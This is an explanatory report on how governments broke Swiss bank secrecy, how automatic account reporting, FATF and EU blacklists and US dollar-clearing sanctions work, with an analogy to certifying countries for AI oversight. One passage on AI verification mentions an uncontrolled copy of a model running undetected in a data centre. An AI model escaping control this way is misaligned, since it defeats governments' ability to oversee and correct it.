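Governments have had more success against secret bank accounts than against profit shifting. For most of the twentieth century, foreigners could keep money in Switzerland without their home tax office finding out. Swiss banks now report on millions of accounts every year, and the Swiss tax authority sends the data abroad. The change began in 2009, when the United States threatened to prosecute UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. By 2018, more than 100 countries and territories had begun to exchange account data automatically. Offshore tax evasion by individuals has fallen by about two-thirds, although some of the money has moved into property and other assets that the exchange does not cover.

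### What the 1934 law protected

The Swiss Banking Act of 1934 made it a crime for bank staff to disclose a client's affairs, including to a foreign tax office. French banks automatically report their French customers' investment income so the tax office can check it against their returns, but Swiss banks sent France no such reports. If a dentist in Paris kept €1 million in Zurich and earned €40,000 a year on it, the French tax office would normally learn of the income only if the dentist declared it. Holding the account was legal, but not declaring the income was tax evasion.

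Few people declared such income. *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023), written for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, estimates that 90% to 95% of offshore financial wealth went unreported around 2007. Researchers who matched leaked records from HSBC's Swiss subsidiary and data from tax amnesties to Scandinavian tax data found that the richest 0.01% of households owned about half of the offshore wealth.

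Secrecy also made offshore wealth hard to measure. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated it from a gap in international statistics. Suppose a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank. US statisticians record that a foreigner owns the shares, but French statisticians cannot see them, and Swiss statisticians leave them out because the owner is not Swiss. The world's recorded liabilities therefore exceed its recorded assets, and the gap indicates how much people hold offshore. By this method, households held about $12 trillion offshore in 2022, or 12% of world GDP. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks in Switzerland managed almost half of all offshore wealth.

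### Requests about one client at a time

Until 2009 most havens refused to sign treaties that would let foreign tax offices ask for bank records. The treaties they then signed were weak because a tax office had to name the taxpayer and show a well-documented suspicion of evasion (Johannesen and Zucman 2014, *The End of Bank Secrecy?*). France, for example, could not ask Switzerland for a list of French account holders. Investigators therefore needed most of the hidden information before they could request it. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

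Supporters replied that even a small risk of detection might deter people. In April 2009 the G20 told each haven to sign at least 12 treaties or face economic sanctions. Every haven agreed within five days, and together they signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. But almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens, which did nothing for the countries losing tax. It would have taken about 11,000 treaties to link every haven with every other country and territory.

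Johannesen and Zucman tested the effect of the treaties with confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The data showed, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks in each quarter from 2003 to 2011. After a haven signed a treaty with a country, deposits held there by that country's residents fell by about 11%. Most of the money that left went to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country. Two years after the crackdown began, havens as a group held as much as before. In one case, a wealth manager was secretly recorded advising one of France's richest people to move undeclared Swiss money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

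The deposit data include money that companies held for ordinary reasons, and they do not show who owns an account held in the name of, for example, a Panamanian shell company. Some people may also have left their money where it was and started declaring it. The researchers found no sign of this among Swiss account holders but could not rule it out elsewhere. Despite these gaps, the study is good evidence that money that can move easily goes where the rules are weakest. It also shows why a haven would stop after signing 12 treaties, since it could then attract deposits from havens that had signed more. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that governments needed a single agreement covering all havens at once.

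### The UBS case

Meanwhile, Bradley Birkenfeld, an American who had been a private banker at UBS, had told the US Justice Department how the bank helped clients evade tax. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in June 2008. That month a federal court in Miami let the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), serve UBS with a "John Doe" summons, which is used to get records about people investigators cannot yet identify.

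UBS had given American prosecutors a strong case. In 2000, after buying the US broker Paine Webber, the bank agreed to report the income of American clients who held US securities. Prosecutors alleged that staff instead helped clients move money into new accounts in the names of sham companies. They also alleged that Swiss bankers carried encrypted laptops and made about 3,800 trips to the United States in 2004 alone to discuss clients' accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*.

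On 18 February 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million and stop serving Americans with undeclared accounts. In return, prosecutors would drop the charge if the bank kept its promises. About $400 million was for taxes and related sums, and the rest was profit UBS had to give up, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2009).

UBS also agreed to name clients, which Swiss law did not let it do. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, got round this by ordering the bank to release data on 255 of them. FINMA believed American charges would have threatened the bank's liquidity and "thus its existence", as it explained in *UBS client data* (2011). UBS had a large American business and, like any global bank, needed access to dollar payments.

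Some of the clients sued, and in January 2010 a Swiss court ruled the order unlawful. The Federal Supreme Court reversed that ruling in July 2011. Its press release, *Übergabe von Kundendaten der UBS durch die Finanzmarktaufsicht (FINMA) an das US-Justizdepartement* (Bundesgericht, 2011), explains that the Banking Act gave the regulator no power to lift secrecy, but that the government could act without a specific law to avert a serious and immediate danger, which the collapse of UBS would have been. Switzerland had thus overridden its own secrecy rule to save its largest bank before its parliament had agreed to any change.

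It is hard to know whether charges would have destroyed UBS. Credit Suisse, the country's other giant bank, pleaded guilty to similar crimes in 2014, paid $2.6 billion and stayed in business for years. But in February 2009 the world was in a banking crisis, and the Swiss government could not safely wait to see whether UBS would survive being charged.

A second agreement in August 2009 covered 4,450 more accounts, according to PBS (2009). The IRS would send Switzerland a treaty request describing the kind of account it wanted, without naming the owners. The IRS (2009) announced that Switzerland would also consider requests about other banks if the facts were similar. Bank secrecy had not yet ended, although a Swiss newspaper called the affair its "death knell", as the law article *Don't Tread on Me* (2010) records. The United States had originally wanted 52,000 names, and other countries still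 had to ask about one person at a time.

### How FATCA works

The United States could not investigate every foreign bank as it had investigated UBS. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign financial institutions to find their American clients and report their accounts to the IRS every year. If an institution refuses, payers in the United States must withhold 30% of certain payments to it, such as interest and dividends on American investments.

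Suppose a Swiss bank holds $10 billion of American shares and bonds that pay $300 million a year. If it refuses to report, it and its clients lose up to $90 million a year. The loss depends on how much the bank has invested in the United States, so even a bank with few American clients has a strong reason to comply. It could avoid the penalty by selling all its American investments, but few large banks could afford to leave the world's biggest capital market.

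The US government negotiated the details of FATCA with other countries from 2012 to 2014 and received the first data in 2015. Almost all financial institutions have agreed to report, according to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026). FATCA removed the main weakness of the treaties, because the IRS no longer has to suspect someone before it learns about an account.

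### The Common Reporting Standard

Few other countries could have made such a threat alone. In September 2013 the G20 endorsed automatic exchange for everyone, and the next year the OECD wrote the rules, known as the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). The first countries exchanged data in 2017, and Switzerland and most others followed in 2018. The system works in four steps:

1. A bank, insurer or fund manager establishes where each account holder lives for tax purposes. If the holder is a private company that mainly collects investment income, it must identify the people behind the company.
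2. It reports the account's balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to the tax authority of its own country.
3. That authority sends the data to the owner's country of residence once a year.
4. The tax office there matches the data to its own taxpayers and can compare them with what those people declared.

By October 2022, more than 110 jurisdictions, including the main offshore centres, were taking part under more than 4,900 bilateral agreements. A depositor who wanted to leave Switzerland could no longer simply choose Singapore or Hong Kong, as they could have in 2009.

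In 2026 Switzerland exchanged data on about four million accounts with 113 states, according to TicinoNews' *La Svizzera ha scambiato dati finanziari con 113 Stati* (2026). The exchange went both ways with 86 of them. Switzerland received data from the other 27 but sent them none, because 14 did not meet confidentiality standards and 13 chose not to receive any. It exchanged nothing with Russia. The 1934 law is still in force, but it no longer hides foreign clients' accounts from the tax offices that receive these reports.

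*Switzerland has done little more than bare minimum to improve transparency* (Knobel and Michel, 2026) argues that the country tends to accept reform only after sustained international pressure. The UBS case supports this view. Knobel and Michel also point out that Switzerland again ranks first for enabling financial secrecy. However, a country can rank high partly because it manages so much money.

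### How much evasion fell

Households still hold about as much wealth offshore, relative to the size of the world economy, as they did 20 years ago. The change is in how much of it they hide from tax offices. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that the untaxed share had fallen to about 27% by 2022, which is why they conclude that evasion fell by a factor of about three. Because the true figure is uncertain, they calculate it under three sets of assumptions:

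| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore wealth that banks fail to report | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of that wealth that evades tax | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of reported wealth that evades tax | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Total offshore wealth that evades tax | 15% | 27% | 37% |

Even the high estimate is less than half the level before 2010. But all three estimates start from the same 30% figure, which comes from Denmark alone.

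The Danish evidence itself is unusually strong. Boas and colleagues obtained every report that foreign banks had sent to Denmark, about 650,000 a year, and linked them to the tax, wealth and bank transfer records of the whole population. They estimate what happened to each 100 kroner that would have stayed hidden without automatic exchange:

- Danes brought 40 kroner home.
- They left 20 kroner abroad but began to declare it.
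- They still did not declare another 10 kroner, but the tax office could now find it through audits.
- The remaining 30 kroner stayed out of the tax office's reach.

The researchers add the first three amounts together and conclude that the offshore tax gap fell by about 70%. That total includes money that auditors could find but may never pursue, and without it the fall is closer to 60%. They also find that the largest response this time was to bring money home, whereas after the treaties of 2009 people mostly moved it to other havens. Most of the money that came back belonged to the richest 0.1% of households, who paid more tax in later years.

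The Danish results may not apply everywhere, because a poorer country may lack the staff to use the data. But the banks that report to Denmark use the same rules for everyone, and Boas and colleagues cite newer studies from France, South Africa and Colombia that also found large improvements.

Studies of deposits alone show a smaller effect. The EU Tax Observatory summarises research that found that foreigners' deposits in havens fell by roughly 12% after the standard began, close to the 11% that Johannesen and Zucman found for the earlier treaties. Deposits are a poor measure of compliance, however, because if a German starts declaring a Swiss account and leaves the money in it, evasion falls without any change in deposits.

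### Banks that do not report

To measure how many reports were missing, Boas and colleagues looked at Danes who had transferred money to or from their own foreign accounts. The banks holding these accounts should have reported them, but in close to 30% of cases Denmark received no report. Some banks may have had an old address or misunderstood the rules, while others may have wanted to protect their clients.

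Havens have little reason to check whether their banks report foreign customers. Singapore's regulator gains no tax by catching a bank that fails to report a Dane, and Denmark cannot send auditors to Singapore. The penalty for a bank that breaks the rules is as low as $762 in one jurisdiction, according to Alstadsæter and colleagues. Governments that required cloud companies to check their customers' identities could face the same problem if they relied on haven states to enforce the checks.

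Estimates of the system's coverage vary widely. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2026) uses official totals from 26 countries and estimates that, for the countries with the most detailed data, the reports cover between 38% and 93% of offshore financial wealth. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) studies leaked accounts from a bank in the Isle of Man. Foreign tax authorities received reports on only half of the wealth the bank was responsible for reporting. Another 32% escaped through loopholes in the rules, and the rest seems to have gone unreported even though the rules covered it. One bank's records cannot represent all banks, but they show that some of the clients most at risk of exposure closed their accounts before the reports began, a kind of evasion that national totals miss.

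Even a criminal conviction may not make a bank comply. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in May 2014 and promised to stop helping American tax evaders. In May 2025 a subsidiary, Credit Suisse Services, pleaded guilty to conspiring to hide more than $4 billion in at least 475 accounts between 2010 and 2021. Bankers had falsified records and processed paperwork for fictitious donations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Services AG Admits to Conspiring with U.S. Taxpayers*. The company agreed to pay $510.6 million and admitted that the bank had broken its 2014 agreement.

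Part of that sum settled a separate investigation in Singapore, where Credit Suisse had held more than $2 billion in undeclared American accounts between 2014 and 2023. After taking over Credit Suisse, UBS noticed the accounts, froze some and told the Justice Department. FATCA had been running for eight years by then, but American officials learned of these accounts because UBS, which had its own history of prosecution, chose to report them.

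### What the rules leave out

Other evaders can avoid being reported even if their bank is honest. The standard requires banks to identify the owners of a company that mainly collects investment income, but not those of a company that appears to run an active business, and bank staff decide which kind a company is. Countries may also let banks ignore owners with less than 25% of a company, so five relatives with 20% each may all go unreported. A richer evader can set up a private "shell bank", which is then responsible for reporting its own owner. US prosecutors alleged that the businessman Robert Brockman used shell banks to hide $2.7 billion from the government.

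An account holder can also change where the report goes. Banks report to the account holder's country of residence, and some countries sell residence or citizenship to investors. A German who convinces a Swiss bank that he lives in such a country may hide his account from the German tax office. If that country has chosen not to receive data, no tax office will learn of the account. Alstadsæter and colleagues cite research suggesting that wealthy evaders use these programmes this way.

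Property is the largest known gap in the standard, which covers only financial assets. Foreigners owned about $136 billion of property in Dubai in 2020, 27% of the total value. Researchers matched leaked ownership records to Norwegian tax returns and found that only 66 of 227 Norwegian tax residents who owned property in Dubai had declared it. A rough calculation based on purchases in England and Wales suggests that about a quarter of the financial wealth that left havens because of the standard went into property. If that is right, the fall in hidden bank accounts overstates the overall fall in evasion.

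Governments are now extending the automatic exchange of information to crypto-assets. Under the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, crypto exchanges and similar businesses must report on their customers much as banks do. Switzerland passed the necessary law in 2025, and the rules were due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Federal Council approves amendment to the automatic exchange of information* (2025). Regfollower reported that Switzerland had planned to send the first data in 2027 to as many as 74 partners. In November 2026 the government approved a list of 57, including every EU member and Britain, with data exchange to begin in 2028, according to Faridi's *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (2026). Because the framework relies on reports from exchanges and similar businesses, it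 will reveal less about people who keep crypto-assets in their own digital wallets and rarely use an exchange.

The United States has never joined the Common Reporting Standard. It sends some account data to other countries under FATCA, but its rules for identifying the people behind companies are less strict. When Argentina offered a tax amnesty in 2016, 45% of the foreign bank deposits that Argentines disclosed were in the United States. Deposits from abroad also rose there after the standard began, according to research that the EU Tax Observatory summarises. Nobody knows how much of this money is there to evade tax, because people may have moved much of it for ordinary reasons. But the United States, which did most to break Swiss secrecy, now offers foreigners some secrecy itself. Other governments would find it very hard to threaten American banks as it threatened UBS.

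## Do blacklists change how haven states behave?

The United States weakened Swiss secrecy by threatening a bank, but governments also put pressure on haven states directly by publishing lists of those that fail international standards. These lists have led many small countries to rewrite their laws, mainly because foreign banks become wary of a listed country. The lists have had much less effect on the places that receive the most shifted profit, which are usually not listed.

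### Why a state becomes a haven

Suppose an island taxes $100 million of local company profits at 20% and collects $20 million. If it cuts the rate to 2% and attracts $2 billion of foreign profit, it collects $42 million. A large country with $500 billion of local profits collects $100 billion at 20%. To break even at 2%, it would have to attract $4.5 trillion, more than four times what multinationals shifted worldwide in 2023. In general, a state gains revenue by becoming a haven if

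low rate × foreign profits attracted + fees > (normal rate − low rate) × local profits.

The fees come from registering companies and licensing banks, and can be worth having even if the tax rate is zero.

*Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) classed about 15% of countries as havens and found that they were small, affluent and unusually well governed. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the chance of being a haven rose from 24% to 63% as the quality of government improved from Brazil's level to Portugal's. The published version (2009) puts the rise at 26% to 61%. This is probably because a low tax rate attracts far more investment to a country whose courts and officials investors trust. Haven business might also pay for better government, so the researchers repeated the test using the origin of each country's legal system, which usually predates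 its time as a haven, and got a similar result. A country that offered light AI rules would need the same kind of trust, because a developer would hesitate to keep valuable model weights where officials might steal them.

A haven has reason to stop being one when its foreign business shrinks or when keeping that business hurts the rest of the economy. The global minimum tax shrinks the business. A blacklist works mainly by making trade and banking harder for the whole country. The threatened loss must be bigger than what the haven earns from the business, and rival havens must face the same threat, because otherwise the business will move to them.

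### The FATF's reviews and lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded by the G7, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. These include standards on how banks identify customers and whether the authorities can find out who owns a company. Experts from other countries review how well each country meets the standards. A new round of reviews began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, this round gives more weight to whether the laws work in practice.

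The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. FATF's *grey list* (2026) explains that countries on the grey list have promised to fix their problems by agreed dates. Being on this list does not itself restrict any transaction. The black list is for countries that have not cooperated. The FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on business with them and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), Iran and North Korea face countermeasures, while Myanmar faces only the extra checks.

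To leave the grey list, a country must complete an action plan and persuade the FATF that its reforms will last. The FATF listed Monaco in June 2024, and Monaco had substantially completed its plan by mid-October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). The FATF removed it on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had been on the list for four years. Vietnam missed all its deadlines. A Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查* (2026), says the FATF will consider further steps if Vietnam makes no concrete progress by February 2027.

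### The EU's tax list

The EU has had its own list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions since December 2017. National finance ministers update it twice a year. They judge countries on tax transparency, fair taxation and measures against profit shifting, according to Mondaq's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*. A country that promises reforms can go on a separate monitoring list instead.

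Each EU member state chooses its own penalties. EY (2025) mentions withholding taxes, stricter rules on foreign subsidiaries and refusing to let companies deduct certain costs. Luxembourg, for example, does not let companies deduct interest and royalties owed to firms in listed jurisdictions. At a 20% tax rate, a company that pays €10 million in royalties to an affiliate in Vanuatu would owe an extra €2 million in tax. The European Court of Auditors (2024) criticised the lack of a uniform approach and, according to Euronews, warned that so much flexibility may weaken the deterrent. A group could shop for jurisdictions within the EU by routing its payments through the member state with the mildest penalties.

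The grey list below is FATF's June list, from *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), minus the four countries that left in October. The EU list comes from *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

| List in late 2026 | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| FATF black list (3) | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea |
| FATF grey list (18) | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
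| EU tax list (8) | American Samoa, Anguilla, Guam, Palau, Russia, Turks and Caicos Islands, US Virgin Islands, Vanuatu |

No jurisdiction is on both the EU's list and one of the FATF's. The two bodies test for different things, but the British Virgin Islands is still the only well-known offshore centre among the 21 jurisdictions the FATF lists.

### How much money a listed country loses

The effect of a listing is hard to measure because countries join the grey list when their institutions are weak, and weak institutions put investors off anyway. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the IMF, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the two effects using data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 economies, mostly emerging and developing. They used a machine-learning method called the lasso to choose which other influences to control for, from a long list that included American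 interest rates and each country's credit rating.

The researchers found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP when a country joined the grey list. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, the loss is about $760 million a quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% to 4% of quarterly GDP. A simpler comparison of the quarters before and after listing showed a sharp fall followed by a recovery. Less money also left the country at the time of listing, which offset part of the loss. Some of the missing money may have moved into informal channels, but the researchers found too little unexplained money in the official statistics to account for most of the fall.

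Kida and Paetzold also describe earlier studies by Kudrle, by Morse and by teams led by Balakina and Collin, which reached mixed results:

| Study | What it covered | Effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on their shares of offshore banking |
| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | Bank flows in 126 countries, 2000–2015 | No significant fall in inflows |
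| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Monthly numbers of international payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received, with no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse (2019) | Bank flows in 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Inflows about 15–16% lower |

Balakina's team used annual data, which can hide a fall that lasts only a few months. Kudrle's result is harder to dismiss, because his study is the only one in the table limited to tax havens. It covers an early period, but it is a reason not to assume that a wealthy offshore centre would lose as much as an average developing country.

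Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the announcement itself, because banks can see a listing coming during the FATF's review and may cut their exposure before the name is published. They estimate that inflows fell by a further 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP when the FATF published the name, at most about a third of the IMF figure. When countries left the list, they regained only 40% to 70% of what they had lost. The two studies can both be right, since the newer one leaves out early adjustment. Its lower figure is the better guide to what publishing a name adds to what banks already know.

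### Banks as the enforcers

The grey list has no legal penalty of its own. Julia Morse, a political scientist, argues that international banks and investors cause these losses, a process she calls "market enforcement".

A bank in Nepal that wants to send or receive dollars usually needs an account at a larger bank abroad, known as a correspondent bank. Suppose the correspondent bank earns $200,000 a year from the account and spends $150,000 checking its payments. If a grey-listing raises the cost of those checks to $250,000, the account loses money and the correspondent bank may close it, even if it doesn't suspect the Nepalese bank of doing anything wrong. Reopening the account takes time and money, which may be why countries recover only part of their losses.

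The payment data fit this explanation, since banks abroad sent fewer payments to listed countries while payments from those countries did not change consistently. Morse also found that the listings increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. This is more direct evidence of how governments behave than any study of capital flows, although passing a law does not prove that officials enforce it.

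A recent change in British law offers a test of her account. Since 30 June 2026, the law has required enhanced checks because of a customer's country only if that country is on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Banks must still make these checks wherever they judge the risk to be high. If they keep avoiding grey-listed countries, this will suggest that their own view of the risk matters more than a specific legal duty.

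### Who escapes the lists, and who pays

The EU's list covers only countries and territories outside the Union, so it cannot include Ireland or the Netherlands. Gidron and colleagues estimate that these two countries and Singapore, which is also not on the list, together received 46% of the profit shifted worldwide in 2023. The list includes three small American territories but not the United States itself, despite the secrecy it offers foreigners. International Tax Review's *EU plays it safe with tax blacklist* made a similar complaint when ministers named 17 jurisdictions and left out known havens.

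The EU can answer that it deals with its own members in other ways. It challenged Ireland over Apple's tax, and a committee of member states reviews members' tax breaks. The European Court of Auditors found that members had followed the committee's recommendations to abolish harmful schemes, though some took a long time to phase them out. The objection applies less to the FATF, because it kept Bulgaria, an EU member, on its grey list for three years. The EU's separate money-laundering list covers only non-EU jurisdictions, so Bulgaria could not appear on it.

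Critics also object that poor countries bear the cost. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and they cite research that links grey-listing to lower development aid. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are on the grey list now. Defenders can rightly reply that a listing would change nothing if it had no cost, but the cost depends on how much a country needs foreign banks, not on how much harm its laws do abroad.

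Some countries may change their laws just enough to get off a list. The OECD started a blacklist of tax havens in 2000, and by 2017 only Trinidad and Tobago was left on it, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Effective Tax Blacklists* (2025). Profit shifting grew rapidly over the same period. Havens got off the list by promising to share information, which nearly all of them could do while keeping their low tax rates. Well-governed havens are especially good at meeting such conditions because they have the lawyers and officials to do it.

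The EU's latest removals raise similar doubts. Panama left the tax list in October 2026 after more than six years, and Vietnam after eight months. Both had made reforms and been granted a new review by an OECD-linked body of how well they share tax information, but ministers removed them before they had passed it. When ministers removed Fiji, Samoa and Trinidad and Tobago, however, they said in a statement that this was a sign of the list's impact (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU updates its list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*). These countries did change their rules, but that does not show that less tax was lost as a result. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise caution that their findings do not show that grey-listing reduces money laundering.

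### Certifying countries for AI oversight

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a comparable system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or AI projects, if they held developers in their territory to agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. Both measures could be conditions of certification, in which case a country that kept trading with an AI haven would risk losing its own certificate.

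The proposal borrows from the FATF and from the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping. The United States, for example, can restrict an airline whose home regulator does not meet international standards, even if the airline itself is safe. This gives the airline a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

Trade restrictions could greatly change a small haven's calculation. Suppose a country earns $50 million a year from AI firms that want light rules, and exports $2 billion of goods to certified countries. If losing its certificate cut those exports by a tenth, its exporters would lose $200 million in sales. A country with few exports, or one already under heavy sanctions, would have much less to lose.

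It is less clear who would enforce an AI blacklist the way banks enforce the FATF's. A bank handles every payment, already checks its customers, and earns little from most small countries compared with the fines it risks. A car importer cannot tell whether a supplier used an uncertified country's AI to design the brakes, and it has no reason to ask unless its government requires it to. Software and advice sold online do not pass through customs.

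Cloud companies are more like banks. They serve customers continuously and can close an account quickly, and regulators in large markets can fine the biggest of them. But a cloud company that turns away a large AI developer gives up far more income than a bank that drops a small client, so governments would probably have to order it to act. There are also few chip makers, but their chips keep working after the sale, whereas a bank's client needs the bank for every payment. Banks could also help by refusing payments to AI firms in uncertified countries. The proposal has possible enforcers, but none with as strong a reason to act unprompted as banks have.

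Certification would also be hard to enforce against powerful states. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, other countries would have to stop buying much of what American technology companies sell. When governments recently faced a milder version of this choice over the minimum tax, they exempted American groups. The FATF's plans for crypto-assets suggest a fairer way to choose which countries to examine. It will review jurisdictions with significant crypto activity and publish its first results in June 2027, according to 品傳媒. An AI organisation could likewise start with the countries that host the most accelerators, rather than those with the least power to object.

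Inspectors would also need evidence of compliance to examine. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. Such checks are easiest for operated copies, because a government can demand records from the company that runs them. An uncontrolled copy might run in a certified country without the government's knowledge. The risk of losing its certificate would give that government a reason to search its data centres, but would not give the copy a reason to leave.

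## How does US law reach conduct abroad?

A blacklist hurts a country mainly by making international banks wary of it. The United States can pressure those banks without an international list, because they need American accounts to make payments in dollars. It prosecutes foreign firms that send forbidden payments through American banks. It also uses secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even when the deal has no other link to the United States. These powers have changed how large banks behave, but Iran, Russia and North Korea have found ways to keep trading.

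### The path of a dollar payment

Suppose a trading company in Dubai buys pumps from an Italian manufacturer for $1 million. The pumps go by ship from Genoa to Dubai, but the money goes through New York:

1. The trading company asks its bank in Dubai to pay, and the bank takes $1 million from the company's dollar account.
2. The Dubai bank keeps its own dollars at a correspondent bank in New York. It sends that bank an instruction, usually through SWIFT, a messaging network that banks own jointly.
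3. The correspondent bank takes $1 million from the Dubai bank's account and passes it to the New York bank where the Italian bank keeps its dollars. Bankers call this dollar clearing.
4. The Italian bank's correspondent credits the Italian bank, which credits the manufacturer.

The United States gains jurisdiction at step 3 because both New York banks are on its territory. The banks must follow the sanctions rules of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). If the Dubai company is a front for an Iranian oil company, clearing the payment exports a financial service to Iran, which US law forbids. American banks therefore use filters to search each payment message for the names of sanctioned countries, companies and people. If the buyer and seller had agreed on euros, the payment would normally have cleared in Europe.

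The banks in Dubai and Italy are outside the United States, but US law also makes it a crime to wilfully cause someone else's violation. A Dubai bank that knows who owns the trading company and leaves the name out of its message causes the New York bank to break the law. Pillsbury's *U.S. Targets Foreign Financial Institutions* describes several such cases that American authorities brought against foreign banks in 2009 and 2010. Companies other than banks can be liable too. In 2023 the tobacco company Godfrey Phillips India agreed to pay $332,500 over a shipment from India to North Korea, because the customer had paid in dollars.

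Some banks have tried to handle dollars without involving New York. British Arab Commercial Bank, in London, opened a dollar account at a foreign bank that claimed it could settle dollars in its own country. According to Steptoe's *OFAC's Case Against British Arab Commercial Bank*, OFAC thought the London bank had ignored warning signs. The French bank UBAF believed it was safe as long as it did not clear dollars directly for sanctioned customers. OFAC disagreed but did not accuse UBAF of concealing anything, according to Steptoe's *OFAC Asserts Jurisdiction Over French Bank's Internal Transfers and Foreign Exchange Transactions* (2021). It remains unclear how thoroughly a small foreign bank must investigate its partners, and a cautious one may refuse the business.

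Some international lawyers doubt that clearing a dollar payment between two foreigners gives the United States jurisdiction over them, arguing that the clearing has too little effect within the country. The US government answers that American banks provide the service on American soil. By one count, cases that relied on dollar clearing made up a fifth of OFAC's enforcement actions from January 2017 to January 2025, but 60% of the $3.2 billion in penalties and settlements.

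In the first 16 months of President Trump's second term, OFAC brought no case that relied on clearing alone. But the Treasury has not given up the claim. In October 2026 it warned foreign banks that they could face civil and criminal penalties if their Iranian business caused Americans to violate sanctions, according to Geo News' *Foreign banks doing business with Iran face US sanctions without warning* (2026).

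### Secondary sanctions

Now suppose the Dubai company pays in dirhams, the local currency, and no American bank is involved. Nobody has caused an American to break the law, and the United States cannot easily prohibit the payment. But it has clear authority over banks in New York, so it can still punish the Dubai bank by forbidding American banks to keep accounts for it. The *Note on Secondary "CAPTA" Sanctions* points out that the foreign bank need not have violated any US law.

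OFAC says that under the Iran sanctions, the Treasury can put strict conditions on a foreign bank's American accounts, or ban them, if it finds that the bank knowingly took part in a sanctionable activity. It then publishes the names of banned banks so that American banks know to refuse them. FATCA, the American law on reporting foreign accounts, also relies on foreign banks' dependence on the US market.

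The threat works because most banks earn far more from dollar business than from any sanctioned country. Suppose a bank makes $5 million a year from Iranian customers and $400 million from business that needs dollars. It should drop the Iranian customers if

chance of losing dollar access × profit from dollar business > profit from sanctioned business.

In this example, a 1.25% chance per year is enough, even if the bank would lose only one year of dollar business. But the same threat has almost no effect on a bank with no dollar business. In 2012 the Treasury cut off Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, from the US financial system for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun kept handling payments for Iranian oil for years, which allowed China's larger banks to stay out of that trade.

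The United States expanded these threats during its war with Iran. On 24 August 2026, while negotiations were stalled, it announced a new round of sanctions called Operation Economic Outcast (Enerdata, *The US launches "Operation Economic Outcast" to increase pressure on Iran*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened anyone who did business with several parts of Iran's economy (MLex, *Iran secondary-sanctions risk expanded under US ‘Operation Economic Outcast’*). In October the Treasury told foreign banks that they "could be targeted at any time without advance notification". This uncertainty strengthens the threat, because a bank cannot wait until just before a deadline to leave Iran.

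### The BNP Paribas case

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to violate American sanctions and agreed to pay $8.97 billion. Between 2004 and 2012, it moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for clients in Sudan, Cuba and Iran. Sudan accounted for about $6.4 billion, Cuba for $1.7 billion and Iran for more than $650 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*.

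In 1997, just after the United States imposed sanctions on Sudan, BNP Paribas's Geneva subsidiary agreed to become the only European correspondent bank for a Sudanese government bank. By 2006 it managed letters of credit, a form of payment guarantee, for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90% of these letters of credit were in dollars. BNP Paribas admitted these details in the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A.* (2014).

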